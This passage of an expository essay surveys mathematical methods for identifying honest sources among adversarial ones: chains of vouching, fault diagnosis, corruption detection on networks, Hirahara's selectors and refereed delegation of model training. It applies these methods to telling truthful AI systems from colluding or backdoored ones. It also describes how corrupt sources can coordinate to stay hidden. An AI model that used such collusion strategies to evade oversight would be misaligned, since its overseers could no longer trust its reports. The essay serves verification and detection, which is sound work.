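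Asking about something else doesn't help, because the adversarial pair can answer every question as if they were the truth-tellers and the disputed fact were reversed. If A and B say that the program contains a backdoor, C and D say that it doesn't. All four give the right answer to anything she can check for herself.

*Corruption Detection on Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2018) gives the argument for any number of sources. If at most half are truthful, the sources can be divided into two camps, each the size of the truthful group, with some left over if the truth-tellers are fewer than half. Either camp could be the truthful one, with everyone else corrupt, and the corrupt sources can choose their answers so that the two cases look identical. No source is truthful in both cases, so the questioner can't be sure that any particular source is truthful.

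She can still pick one of two equal camps at random and be right half the time. Wildon considers a room in which exactly a quarter of the people are knights. At worst, the spies form three camps, each the same size as the knights' camp and each behaving as if its own members were the knights. A random choice then succeeds one time in four.

All this assumes that the questioner's only evidence is what the sources tell her. Some methods need only one honest source, but she must be able to check part of the work herself.

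### A chain that ends in a truth-teller

A strict majority of truth-tellers is enough, and a simple procedure finds one of them. The questioner starts a chain with any one source. She then asks the last source in the chain whether a source she hasn't yet considered is reliable. If the answer is yes, she adds the new source to the end of the chain, and if it is no, she discards both sources. Whenever the chain is empty, she starts a new one with the next source, without asking a question. Once she has considered every source, the last one in the chain is a truth-teller.

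Each discarded pair contains at least one adversarial source, because if the accuser is a truth-teller, the accused source is adversarial, and otherwise the accuser is. Discarding a pair therefore leaves truth-tellers in a strict majority among the remaining sources. At the end, only the chain remains, so it contains at least one truth-teller. Each member has vouched for the next, and truth-tellers vouch only for truth-tellers, so every source after a truth-teller in the chain is also a truth-teller. The last source must therefore be one.

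Each question deals with one new source, and the first source needs no question, so *n* sources take at most *n* − 1 questions. Suppose A and C are the adversarial systems among the five, though the questioner doesn't know this.

| Question | Answer | Chain afterwards | Discarded so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A about B | "Reliable" (true) | A, B | None |
| B about C | "Unreliable" (true) | A | B, C |
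| A about D | "Unreliable" (false) | Empty | A, B, C, D |
| None needed | None | E | A, B, C, D |

E is the only system left at the end, and it is a truth-teller. A's lie about D removed a truthful system, but it also removed A. If A had vouched for D instead, D would have joined the chain and vouched for E, and E would again have been last in the chain. The procedure does not establish whether the systems it discards are truthful, and here B and D both were.

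She can stop early if she knows that at most ℓ sources are adversarial. Each discarded pair contains at least one adversarial source, so once the chain is longer than the number that could remain, its last member must be a truth-teller. If ℓ is two, for instance, and A vouches for B and B vouches for C, she can stop after two questions and trust C, because all three can't be adversarial. She never needs more than 2ℓ − 1 questions, which is three in this example.

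### The same majority for random gods

Vallstrom proves that a puzzle with *n* gods has a solution if and only if the non-random gods outnumber the random ones. The non-random gods can be any mixture of truth-tellers and liars, because nested questions get the truth from both. The sources that follow a known rule, honest or not, therefore have to be in the majority.

His method for finding a non-random god resembles the chain. He asks one god about each of the others in turn until it says that one of them is random. At least one of the two, the god that answered or the god it named, must be random, so he sets both aside and starts again with the rest. If the god says that none of the others is random, either it is random itself or no god is, so he can safely set it aside alone. This method can take many questions, because one god may have to report on all the others. The chain needs at most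 *n* − 1 questions to find a non-random god if the questioner puts them in nested form.

To prove that an honest majority is necessary, Vallstrom supposes that the random gods happen to give the least helpful answers possible. Without that majority, no method is certain to work, but such bad luck becomes less likely with every question. With two truth-tellers and two random sources, a series of easy questions would almost always reveal which are which, though adversarial sources could pass the same test. The threshold is therefore much less of an obstacle in practice when the bad sources are random.

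### The exact number of questions

Suppose a room holds 100 people and the questioner knows only that knights outnumber spies. She could ask everyone about everyone else and believe the majority each time, which would take 9,900 questions. She could instead use the chain to find a knight in at most 99 questions, then ask that knight about everyone else in another 99, for a total of at most 198. The best possible method needs 148.

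Identifying all *n* people when at most ℓ are spies takes *n* + ℓ − 1 questions in the worst case. Pavel Blecher proved this in 1983, and Wildon found it independently. Gasarch's *Truth Tellers and Normals* explains Blecher's method for a room of truth-tellers and "normals", who may answer honestly or not. With 100 people and a bare majority of truth-tellers, ℓ is 49, so the worst case takes 100 + 49 − 1 = 148 questions.

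Wildon's method saves questions by reusing answers from the search for a knight. The questioner picks a candidate and asks other people about him. If the accusers outnumber the supporters, the questioner sets aside the candidate and everyone asked about him, lowers ℓ by the number of accusers and tries a new candidate. If ℓ people support the candidate, he must be a knight, because otherwise he and his supporters would all be spies, exceeding the limit of ℓ. The questioner then asks this knight all further questions.

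One answer from the knight can settle the identity of several people. Suppose a rejected candidate had three accusers and two supporters, and the knight says whether that candidate is a spy. If he is, both supporters lied and must be spies, so only the three accusers remain in doubt. If he is a knight, the three accusers are spies, and only the two supporters remain in doubt.

To prove that no method can do better, Wildon describes an opponent who supplies all the answers. The opponent replies "spy" to the first ℓ − 1 questions, then vouches for anyone who hasn't yet come up. When the questioner asks about people connected by the early accusations, the opponent accuses each one except the last in each connected group. With these answers, anyone she hasn't asked about since the opening accusations could still be either a knight or a spy, so she has to ask about all *n* people after the first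 ℓ − 1 questions. For five systems with at most two adversarial, that means one opening accusation and five more questions, the total of six in the earlier table.

Finding one knight takes fewer questions, 2ℓ − B(ℓ), where B(ℓ) is the number of 1s when ℓ is written in binary. Since 49 is 110001 in binary, a questioner facing up to 49 spies needs 98 − 3 = 95 questions. The total number of people makes no difference, because any 2ℓ + 1 of them include a majority of knights and she can ignore the rest. For example, finding a truth-teller among a thousand systems takes three questions if at most two of them are adversarial.

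Martin Aigner showed that this many questions are enough, using a method that works like a knockout tournament. Everyone starts as a group of one. The questioner takes two groups of equal size and asks the last member of one whether the last member of the other is a knight. If the answer is yes, the groups join into one twice as large. If not, she sets both aside, since together they contain at least as many spies as knights. She stops when no two remaining groups are the same size. Their sizes are then different powers of two, so the largest group outnumbers all the others combined, and its last member must be a knight.

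Britnell and Wildon (2014), in *The majority game with an arbitrary majority*, found a flaw in Aigner's proof that no method can use fewer questions, and gave a correct one. The result also disproved Wildon's 2009 conjecture that the minimum was 2ℓ − 1. The tournament needs slightly fewer questions than that unless ℓ is a power of two, and with 49 spies it saves two.

The questioner might instead want to find an adversarial source, perhaps to shut it down. The next table compares the goals, using Wildon's results for sources that may answer as they like and for sources that always lie.

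| Goal | 5 sources, at most 2 bad: adversarial | 5 sources, at most 2 bad: always lie | 100 sources, at most 49 bad: adversarial | 100 sources, at most 49 bad: always lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a truth-teller | 3 | 3 | 95 | 95 |
| Find a bad source, knowing that one exists | 4 | 4 | 99 | 98 |
| Find a bad source or show that there are none | 5 | 4 | 100 | 99 |
| Identify everyone | 6 | 4 | 148 | 99 |

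Finding an adversarial source among *n* sources takes *n* − 1 questions if the questioner knows that there is one, and *n* if she doesn't. Lowering the maximum number of adversarial sources doesn't reduce these numbers. After *n* − 2 questions, there are at least two sources she hasn't asked about, and if every answer so far has been favourable, either could be the only adversarial one.

Sources that always lie are easier to catch because they can't vouch for a truth-teller. Suppose that at most one of 100 sources is bad, and the questioner pairs them up and asks one member of each pair about the other. If a bad source always lies, a favourable answer clears both members, because they must be of the same type and can't both be bad. If a bad source is adversarial and may sometimes tell the truth, a favourable answer clears only the member she asked about, since the other could be a bad source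 answering truthfully. In the worst case, classifying all 100 sources takes 51 questions if a bad source always lies and 100 if it is adversarial.

She may also have to choose between finding a truth-teller and finding a bad source in the fewest questions. Wildon shows that if the bad sources always lie, a single strategy can do both, each in the smallest possible number of questions. This can be impossible when the bad sources are adversarial. With seven sources, at most three of them adversarial, finding a truth-teller takes four questions and finding a bad source takes six if she knows that one exists, but no single strategy guarantees both within those limits.

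These are all worst-case figures. Wildon also simulated a method that builds several chains of people who vouch for each other, then links the chains. It usually identified everyone in a room of 100 in just over 130 questions when knights were barely in the majority. He hasn't proved that it never needs more than 148 questions. The simulated spies followed a fixed rule or answered at random, so cleverer spies might make the method perform worse.

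### When each source can report on only some of the others

So far, the questioner could ask any source about any other. But a unit in a computer may only be able to test the units it is connected to, and an AI system may have grounds to judge only some of the others. Preparata, Metze and Chien's 1967 model covers this case. The designer decides in advance which units test which, and a central observer then uses all the results to work out which units are faulty.

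A set of units could be the faulty ones if, assuming they are, every other unit has reported correctly. The observer can't tell which units are faulty when two different sets could explain the same results. *The g-good-neighbor diagnosability of product networks under the PMC model* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses Dahbura and Masson's 1984 criterion for telling two such sets apart. The sets always produce different results if some unit outside both tests a unit that belongs to only one of them. The tester works in either case, so its report rules out one of the sets. If no such test exists, the faulty units can produce the same results in both cases.

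If up to *t* units may be faulty, identifying every faulty unit requires two conditions, which Duarte and colleagues attribute to Hakimi and Amin in 1974. The system needs at least 2*t* + 1 units, so that working units are in the majority, and each unit needs at least *t* others to test it. If a unit had only *t* − 1 testers, they could all be faulty, and the observer would have no reliable report on whether that unit was the *t*th fault.

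In the ring of five systems, each system has only one tester, so the reports are certain to identify every fault only if there is at most one. That is why B remained in doubt when there could be two. If each system instead reports on the next two, so that A reports on B and C, the ten reports are enough to identify up to two faulty systems. A questioner who can choose each question after hearing the last answer needs at most six questions. For a hundred systems with up to 49 faults, tests fixed in advance require 49 testers for each system, or 4,900 tests in all, while a questioner choosing one question at a time needs at most 148.

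Engineers have looked for ways to use fewer tests. One is to choose tests based on earlier results, an idea that Duarte and colleagues trace to Hakimi and Nakajima in 1984. Other researchers assume that the faults are spread out. Wang and colleagues study networks in which every working unit has at least *g* working neighbours. This excludes the case where all of a working unit's neighbours fail together, so the same tests can identify more faults. The assumption is reasonable if units fail independently, but an adversary choosing which units to corrupt might pick an arrangement that the assumption excludes.

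### Why good connections defeat collusion

Alon, Mossel and Pemantle reduce the number of reports by trying to identify most of the sources rather than all of them. They have in mind networks such as banks or government agencies that audit one another, and they allow corrupt members to coordinate in any way. The result depends on whether the network is an expander, meaning roughly that every group of members has many links to the rest.

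Their definition includes a number δ, the share of sources that may remain unidentified. In a network of 100,000 sources with δ at 1%, any group of up to 2,000 must have more neighbours outside the group than it has members, and any group of 1,000 must have at least one link to any separate group of 25,000. The number of links each source needs depends on δ but not on the size of the network, so the total number of reports grows in proportion to the number of sources. In a network of a few dozen sources, however, a δ of 1% would require each source to have links to most of the others.

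The questioner keeps only the links between sources that vouch for each other, which divides the network into clusters. Each cluster contains only one type of source, because a truth-teller never vouches for a corrupt source. Nearly all the truth-tellers end up in one cluster. If they didn't, she could divide them into two large groups with no link between them, which the definition rules out.

Suppose 52,000 of the sources are truthful. Then at least 51,000 of them must be in a single cluster. That is more than half the network, so the questioner knows this cluster is truthful, and she can learn the type of all but fewer than 1,000 sources from its members' reports. The corrupt sources can vouch for each other, but they can't form a cluster that large or break up the truthful one.

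With a narrower majority, the network may contain two clusters, each nearly half its size, that accuse each other. Alon and colleagues prove that the reports still determine which cluster is truthful, even if truth-tellers outnumber corrupt sources by just one. But they also show that finding a truthful majority that fits the reports is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast on every large network.

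In a badly connected network, a questioner may be unable to identify a truthful source even when a large majority are truthful. One example is a ring of a hundred sources, each reporting on both of its neighbours. An adversary corrupts every tenth source, leaving ten stretches of nine, and then corrupts one whole stretch, for a total of 19 corrupt sources. The ten spaced-out sources accuse both of their neighbours. The sources in every stretch, including the corrupt one, vouch for their neighbours within the stretch and accuse the spaced-out source at either end. All ten stretches look the same, so a questioner who knows only that up to 19 sources may be corrupt can't be sure that any particular source is truthful.

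The adversary needs to corrupt a smaller share of the sources in a larger ring. In a ring of 40,000, corrupting every 200th source and one whole stretch takes 399 sources, which is less than 1%. The questioner then can't be certain which stretches are truthful, but a random guess is usually right. A stretch picked at random is truthful nine times in ten in the ring of a hundred, and 199 times in 200 in the larger ring.

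### How hard it is to choose whom to corrupt

The adversary in the ring needed to corrupt the right sources. In *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (first released in 2018), Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan (2019) ask how hard that choice is in general. They define a network's critical number as the smallest number of corrupt members that can prevent the questioner from identifying even one truthful member. In a star, where a hub is linked to four or more members that aren't linked to each other, the critical number is two. The adversary corrupts the hub and one other member. The hub accuses everyone else and they all accuse the hub, so any of them could be its accomplice. If the network has an even number of members and they can all report on one another, the adversary needs to corrupt half of them.

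Their method for finding a truthful member uses the same idea as the chain. The questioner removes any two neighbours with an accusation between them, since at least one must be corrupt, and repeats this until no accusations remain. She then picks the largest group still connected by links. Its members are certain to be truthful if the number of corrupt members is at most half the critical number, and she doesn't need to know either number. The work grows only in proportion to the number of links.

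Jin and colleagues also show that the critical number is closely related to the smallest number of sources an adversary needs to cut the network into small pieces and take over one of them. For the ring of a hundred, that number is 19. Their bounds place the critical number between 10 and 19, so the method is certain to work with up to five corrupt sources. They suspect, but haven't proved, that finding a truthful member is computationally hard when the number of corrupt sources is between half the critical number and the critical number.

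The adversary's task is harder. Jin and colleagues prove that estimating the critical number to within any fixed factor is NP-hard if the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, is true. In that case, no fast method can always find a set of members to corrupt whose size is within a fixed factor of the smallest possible.

This hardness result gives the questioner less protection than the paper's title suggests. The same paper describes a fast method for choosing whom to corrupt. The method corrupts more parties than the minimum, but only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so an adversary with enough resources can use it. The hardness result also concerns worst-case networks, whereas weak points are easy to see in a ring or a star. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may have very low critical numbers, for instance if three powerful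 institutions audit only each other.

Alon and colleagues also concede that honest auditors make mistakes. They leave open what happens if each honest auditor misreports a neighbour with some small probability, and note that certainty about any one auditor is then impossible. That matters for AI systems, whose ability to judge each other is an empirical question. The choice of whom to corrupt matters less when there are only five systems and each can report on all the others, because every position is equally useful to the adversary, who needs to control any three.

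## When is a single honest source enough?

An adversary who controls three of the five systems can hide the two truthful ones only because the questioner has no information except what the systems tell her. But some questions break into smaller ones, and she can answer the smallest herself. A source that answers the larger question falsely must then either contradict itself somewhere or say something false that she can check. One honest source can be enough for such questions, however many adversarial sources there are.

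In the simplest case, the honest source can provide evidence that the questioner can check. Suppose she wants to know whether any input of at most 100 characters unlocks the program without a password. She asks each of the five systems for such an input and runs the program on each one she receives. If any input works, the answer is yes. If none does, the answer is no, because the honest system would have sent a working input if one existed. This method works even if the other four systems are adversarial.

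Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990), in *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, describe this method for any question whose yes answers have short evidence. They compare the questioner to a judge who hears two lawyers. Both lawyers know the case thoroughly, but one wants the judge to learn the facts and the other wants to fool him. The judge has little time and doesn't know which lawyer is honest. The paper sets aside the case of an honest majority as uninteresting, since the judge could then take a vote.

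### Following a disagreement down

A yes answer doesn't always come with evidence the questioner can check in one go. If a source says White can force a win in a long board game, the full evidence is a strategy with a reply to everything Black might do, which could be far too long to read.

Hirahara (2015), in *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many*, defines a procedure for such cases and calls it a selector. It can question two oracles, A₀ and A₁, about a problem with yes-no answers. Let L(x) be the correct answer to question x. If at least one of the two oracles gives the correct answer to every question, the selector S must satisfy

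Pr[S(x) = L(x)] ≥ 2/3 for every x.

The selector must also be efficient, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The probability comes from the selector's own coin tosses. Running it 101 times and taking the majority answer cuts the chance of error below one in a thousand. A deterministic selector tosses no coins and is always right.

If the two oracles agree, their answer is correct, because one of them is honest. The selector has to choose between them only when they disagree. For example, one oracle might answer "true" and the other "false" when the questioner asks about the formula "there is an x such that for all y, x or y", where x and y can each be true or false. The formula is true, because setting x to true makes "x or y" true for every y.

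She sets x to true and then to false, and asks both oracles about the two simpler formulas that result. They disagree about the one where x is true, so she sets y to true and then to false in that formula.

| Formula | Honest oracle | Dishonest oracle |
|---|---|---|
| There is an x such that for all y, x or y | True | False |
| For all y, true or y | True | False |
| For all y, false or y | False | False |
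| True or true | True | True |
| True or false | True | False |

The questioner can evaluate the last two formulas herself. "True or false" is true, so the second oracle has said something false, and she trusts the first.

The dishonest oracle would still have contradicted itself if it had changed its later answers. If it had said that "for all y, true or y" is true, the original formula would have to be true, and it had already called that false. If it had said that "true or false" is true, it would have contradicted its claim that "for all y, true or y" is false.

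In general, the questioner combines each oracle's answers to the two simpler formulas to see what they imply about the larger formula. If both oracles' answers imply the same thing, it must be right, since one of the oracles is honest, and whichever oracle said the opposite about the larger formula is dishonest. If their answers imply different things, the oracles must disagree about at least one of the simpler formulas, and the questioner moves on to that one. Hirahara proves that this works for every downward self-reducible problem, meaning one where anyone who knows the answers to shorter questions of the same kind can quickly work out the answer to a longer one.

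A formula with 50 variables takes about a hundred questions to each oracle. Working it out directly could mean trying more than a thousand trillion combinations of true and false.

Besides giving the right answer, the honest oracle showed the questioner which of the dishonest oracle's answers to pursue. The dishonest oracle said that the formulas in the second and third rows were both false, and only one of these answers was a lie. Without the honest oracle's answers, she would have had to guess which one, and with 50 variables she might have had to guess correctly dozens of times in a row.

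### A knockout among many oracles

Hirahara extends the selector from two oracles to many, as long as at least one is honest. The questioner asks every oracle her question and separates them into a yes group and a no group. She picks one oracle from each group, runs the selector on that pair, and eliminates the oracle that disagrees with the selector's answer. She repeats this until one group is empty, then accepts the other group's answer. Each run eliminates one oracle, so *m* oracles need at most *m* − 1 runs.

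When two dishonest oracles meet, the selector may eliminate either one. The final answer is still right as long as one honest oracle survives. An honest oracle plays at most *m* matches. If the selector's chance of failing in each match is at most 1/(3*m*), the honest oracle's chance of being eliminated is at most one in three. The questioner can make this risk as small as she likes by running the selector more times in each match. With 100 oracles, an error rate of one in 10,000 per match keeps the total risk below 1%. The number of repetitions she needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of oracles. A deterministic selector never fails, so it adds no risk.

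Suppose that only E is honest among the five systems. E and A say that a formula is true, while B, C and D say that it is false. If A meets B first, either may be eliminated. E then defeats every opponent it meets, and the questioner correctly concludes that the formula is true. A may also survive, because it told the truth about this formula, though it lies about others. The knockout therefore answers her question but doesn't show that the survivors are honest, so she has to run it again for the next disputed question. With a deterministic selector, though, she can be sure that every system she has eliminated is dishonest, whereas she can't be sure of this for the systems that the chain discards.

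Feige and colleagues had already used a knockout for board games. Two oracles that disagree about who wins from a given position play the game out, each taking the side it said would win, and the questioner discards the loser. An honest oracle always picks the winning side and plays winning moves, so it can't lose.

Feige and colleagues also solved a harder version in which the replies arrive without the senders' names. A cheater can then discredit the right side by joining it and playing badly, because the questioner can't tell whose moves to ignore. If she followed every combination of moves, the number of positions would grow exponentially. Instead, she keeps a grid of positions with no more rows or columns than there are oracles. The honest oracle's moves ensure that some row or column always consists entirely of positions the true winner can still win.

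This version also covers a single honest source whose messages pass through an adversary, if each reply has a reasonable chance of arriving intact. If that chance is 5%, independently for each reply, asking a question a hundred times has a 99.4% chance of producing at least one true reply. The questioner treats the replies as if they came from a hundred anonymous oracles. Unlike the search for a knight, this method doesn't require any source to stay reliable from one question to the next.

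### How hard the problem can be

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the time or memory needed to solve them. A problem in a class is complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it, which makes it one of the hardest in the class. Hirahara shows that if one complete problem for a class has a selector, then every complete problem for that class has one.

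PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE-complete problems include evaluating formulas built from "there is" and "for all" and solving some board games with a limited number of moves. Every PSPACE-complete problem has a deterministic selector, and no problem outside PSPACE has one.

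To see why only problems in PSPACE can have deterministic selectors, imagine two players who make up the oracles' answers. One tries to make the selector output yes, and the other tries to make it output no. The player on the side of the truth can always win by answering honestly, so finding out which player has a winning strategy answers the original question. A computer can do this in PSPACE by exploring one line of play at a time and reusing the same memory.

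Selectors that toss coins can handle harder problems, up to those complete for the class EXP^NP. NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have short evidence, such as the input that unlocks the program. EXP^NP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time if it can consult a perfect solver for NP problems. It includes all of PSPACE and is probably much larger.

A small example shows the idea behind this result. Suppose a formula has four variables, and a string of four digits gives each one a value, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The questioner wants the largest string, read as a number, that makes the formula true. One oracle answers 1010 and the other answers 1100. She can identify a wrong oracle by checking only 1100. If it makes the formula true, the first oracle was wrong, because a larger string than 1010 works. If it doesn't, the second oracle was wrong.

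In the EXP^NP version, the strings are exponentially long and she can't read them. She has to find out which is larger, and whether it satisfies an exponentially long formula, by asking about a small number of points. Comparing randomly chosen digits would almost certainly miss a single difference, so she asks each oracle for values of a polynomial that encodes its string. For a string of four digits *abcd*, the polynomial is

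*a*(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) + *b*(1 − *x*)*y* + *cx*(1 − *y*) + *dxy*.

When *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, this polynomial gives one of the four digits, but the questioner can also ask for its value at other numbers. The strings 0110 and 0111 differ only in the last digit, and their polynomials differ by *xy*. Modulo 101, *xy* is nonzero at 10,000 of the 10,201 possible points, so she can detect the difference 98% of the time by checking a single random point.

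Setting *x* to 0 leaves a polynomial for the first half of the string, so she can test whether the first halves differ, choose the half that contains the first difference, and repeat. With a billion digits, this takes about thirty rounds. The oracle with a 1 at the first difference has the larger string, and she questions it further to check that the string satisfies the formula. This check in Hirahara's work builds on a 1991 result by Babai, Fortnow and Lund, which also uses polynomials to detect one violated condition among exponentially many by testing random points. A dishonest oracle's answers might not match any such polynomial, so she also runs a test that detects large deviations from a polynomial and a procedure that corrects small ones.

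Hirahara also proves that every problem with a selector is in a class called S₂^exp. For a problem in this class, two opposing sides each write an exponentially long argument without seeing the other's, and a judge with exponential time reads both. The side with the right answer can always write an argument that wins, whatever the other side writes. Problems with selectors belong to the class because each side can write out all of its oracle's answers, and the judge can run the selector on them.

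| Type of selector | Exists for the complete problems of | Can't exist outside |
|---|---|---|
| No coin tosses, and all questions chosen in advance | P^NP (like EXP^NP, but with polynomial time) | S₂^p (like S₂^exp, but with short arguments and polynomial time) |
| No coin tosses, but questions may depend on earlier answers | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Coin tosses allowed | EXP^NP | S₂^exp |

Hirahara left open whether selectors exist for the hardest problems in the gap between EXP^NP and S₂^exp. Hirahara also left open whether NEXP-complete problems have selectors, although NEXP, the class of problems whose yes answers have evidence of up to exponential length, lies inside EXP^NP. An easier problem doesn't automatically have a selector, because its oracle can also answer fewer of the questioner's follow-up questions.

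### Testing one oracle without a partner

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, introduced a way to test a single oracle, in their case a computer program that might contain bugs. An instance checker queries the program and then accepts or rejects its answer to a particular question x. If the program is correct on every question, the checker must accept with high probability. If the program's answer to x is wrong, the checker must reject with high probability. If the program answers x correctly but gets some other question wrong, the checker may accept or reject.

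In a standard example, a program claims that two networks of points and links have different shapes, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, relabels its points at random, and asks the program whether the result has the same shape as the first network. If the shapes differ, a correct program's answer always matches the coin. If they are the same, the relabelled network contains no information about which one the checker picked, so the program's answer matches the coin only half the time. The chance that a false claim passes twenty rounds is less than one in a million.

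Hirahara shows that any problem with an instance checker also has a selector. The questioner runs the checker on the first oracle's answer to x, uses that answer if the checker accepts it, and otherwise uses the second oracle's. The checker may reject a correct answer only if the first oracle is wrong on other inputs. The second oracle must then be the honest one, so it gives the same answer to x.

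The reverse is probably false. In the largest-string problem, a single oracle could name a string that satisfies the formula but isn't the largest. The questioner could verify that the string works, but not that it is the largest. A second, honest oracle would name a larger one. An instance checker has no second oracle, so it must get convincing evidence for both yes and no answers from the oracle it is testing. For this reason, EXP^NP-complete problems can't have instance checkers unless EXP^NP and NEXP are the same class.

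The difference may arise for much easier problems too. Satisfiability is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a formula can be made true by some assignment of true and false to its variables. With two oracles, one of them honest, the questioner can ask both for an assignment that works and conclude that none exists if neither supplies one. With one oracle, she has no obvious way to test the claim that no assignment works. *Is Satisfiability Checkable?*, a 2004 post on the blog Computational Complexity, listed the existence of a checker for satisfiability as an open question, and Hirahara still described it as unknown in 2015.

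PSPACE-complete problems do have instance checkers, as do complete problems for EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time without a solver for NP. So a questioner with formulas like the one in the worked example could test a single oracle. The test would need random points and polynomials and carry some risk of error, whereas a second, honest oracle would let her use short logical steps with no risk of error. If the checker rejected the single oracle's answer, she would also have no other source for the right one.

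### Assumptions behind the theorems

A selector depends on at least one of its two oracles being honest. If both are dishonest and give the same false answer, the questioner accepts it without warning. An instance checker would probably reject it.

In complexity theory, a mathematical proof can guarantee that one of the oracles is honest. Hirahara was mainly interested in programs that need a short hint, called advice, which is the same for all questions of a given length. If the hint is ten bits long, there are 1,024 possible hints, and running the program with each one gives 1,024 oracles. One of them must be honest because one of the hints is correct, so a selector can find the answer without being given the hint. Someone with five AI systems has no such proof. If all five are copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, there may be no honest source among them.

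The theorems also assume a precisely defined function, so that each question has one correct answer and the questioner knows how it relates to simpler questions. "Does this program contain a backdoor?" qualifies only once she has defined "backdoor" exactly, for example by asking whether any input of at most 100 characters unlocks the program. Nobody has a procedure for reducing a question like "Is this research plan wise?" to steps that she can compute.

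The honest oracle must be correct on every question, including the odd ones that come up only as steps in the procedure. If it had mistakenly said in the worked example that "for all y, true or y" is false, both oracles' answers would have implied that the original formula was false, and the questioner would have trusted the dishonest one. An AI system that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, has about a 37% chance of answering a hundred questions without a mistake.

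Finally, the definition of a selector assumes that each oracle's answers are fixed in advance. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser's *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* uses this condition to distinguish an oracle from a prover, which may base its answers on earlier questions. The worked example doesn't need the condition, because an oracle that changes its answers still ends up contradicting itself or saying something plainly false. The method for EXP^NP does, because an oracle that adapted could give honest values at the random points and so send the search for the first difference to the wrong place. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* cites results that a questioner with two opposing provers who can adapt over many turns can solve exactly the problems in EXP. Fixed answers therefore let her solve more problems, unless EXP and EXP^NP are equal.

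Fortnow and colleagues show how a questioner can enforce fixed answers when she has many provers who can't communicate with each other. She puts each question to a new group of provers, chosen at random, and rejects the proof if the members of any group disagree. With AI systems, she could similarly put each question to several fresh copies with no memory of the earlier ones. The copies might all give the same false answer, but they couldn't adapt it to what she had already asked.

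## Can a dispute between AI systems show which one is right?

A questioner can expose a dishonest oracle by following a disagreement about a formula down to its smallest parts, and the same idea works for long computations. Suppose two companies each claim to have trained a model exactly as a client asked, but they return different models. The client has far too little computing power to repeat the training, but she can find out which company is wrong by repeating one small part of it.

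### The first step on which two records differ

In refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described in 2013, a client gives the same computation to two providers, and a referee resolves any disagreement. A computation is a series of steps, each starting from the state in which the previous one ended. If the providers start from the same state and finish in different ones, there must be a first step where their results differ. They agree on the input to that step but not on its output, so at least one of them ran it incorrectly. The referee, who may be the client, finds that step and reruns it to check their outputs.

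She can use binary search to find the step where the two records diverge. If they agree at the halfway point, they diverge somewhere in the second half. Otherwise, they diverge in the first half. For a million steps, the search takes about twenty comparisons. The providers send her hashes, which are short fingerprints of their states, instead of the full states. A provider can't later swap in a different state, because in practice nobody can find two states with the same hash.

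*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to machine learning. The state of a model in training includes all its parameters and can fill many gigabytes. Hashing it takes about 15 seconds for a model with eight billion parameters, which is too long to do after every step. In Verde, each provider saves the model's state at only a few points and recomputes the states in between if a dispute arises.

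Suppose the training had 8,000 steps and each provider saved 20 states. The first comparison narrows the dispute to 400 steps. Both providers rerun those, saving 20 more states, and the second comparison narrows it to 20 steps. They rerun those too, and the third comparison finds the first step where their results differ. Each provider has then rerun 420 steps, about 5% of the training. For the model with eight billion parameters, the saved states take up a few hundred gigabytes. Saving 100 states each time would cut the rerun work to about 1% of the training but require several terabytes.

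Even one training step may be too much for the referee to rerun, so Verde has a second phase. A step consists of many operations, such as multiplying two matrices, and the referee compares hashes to find the first operation on which the providers differ. If one of them used the wrong operation, she can see that from the client's instructions. If they differ about an input, she can trace it to an earlier record on which they agreed. She has to rerun the operation only if the inputs match and the outputs don't. Arun and colleagues say this takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

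The referee will accept the correct result if at least one provider is honest, however many others there are, because an honest provider never loses a dispute. If all of them are dishonest, the referee will accept a false result. Verde establishes only that a provider ran the right program. If the program is a language model that gets a question wrong, two honest providers will return the same wrong answer, and there will be no dispute.

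### When honest computers disagree

Refereed delegation assumes that honest providers get exactly the same result, but computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can affect the rounding. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. So −100,000,000 + (100,000,000 + 1) comes to 0, while (−100,000,000 + 100,000,000) + 1 comes to 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) divide long sums among many small units, and different GPU models add the parts in different orders. Two honest providers could disagree, and the referee would wrongly blame one of them.

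Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that fixes the order of addition. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum. RepOps lets a GPU work on many entries at once but always adds the terms within an entry in the same order. This slows the computation, and the table shows how much longer RepOps took than standard software.

| Model | GPU | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
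|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

If two providers train the one-billion-parameter model on the larger GPU, they use about 3.3 times as much computing in total as training it once. Cryptographic proofs don't require a second provider, but they take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation itself.

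These measurements cover only RepOps. Arun and colleagues calculated the resources needed to settle a dispute but did not measure them. Their figures for matrix multiplication also conflict. The introduction gives an overhead below 30% for large matrices, but the benchmarks show about 35% on one GPU and 60–70% on another. RepOps also works only with 32-bit numbers on a single GPU, whereas developers usually train large models on many GPUs and often with less precise numbers.

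### Choosing the better of two models

A dispute can also be about which of two models is more accurate. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies a learner helped by two provers, one of them honest. Its example is a researcher choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking a single prediction may require an expensive laboratory experiment.

In the simplest version, she picks proteins at random and asks both provers what each model predicts and what an experiment would show. As with a selector, she can accept any value that both provers give. If they disagree, she checks one disputed value herself and then relies on the prover that got it right. She needs at most one experiment, though the provers may need many.

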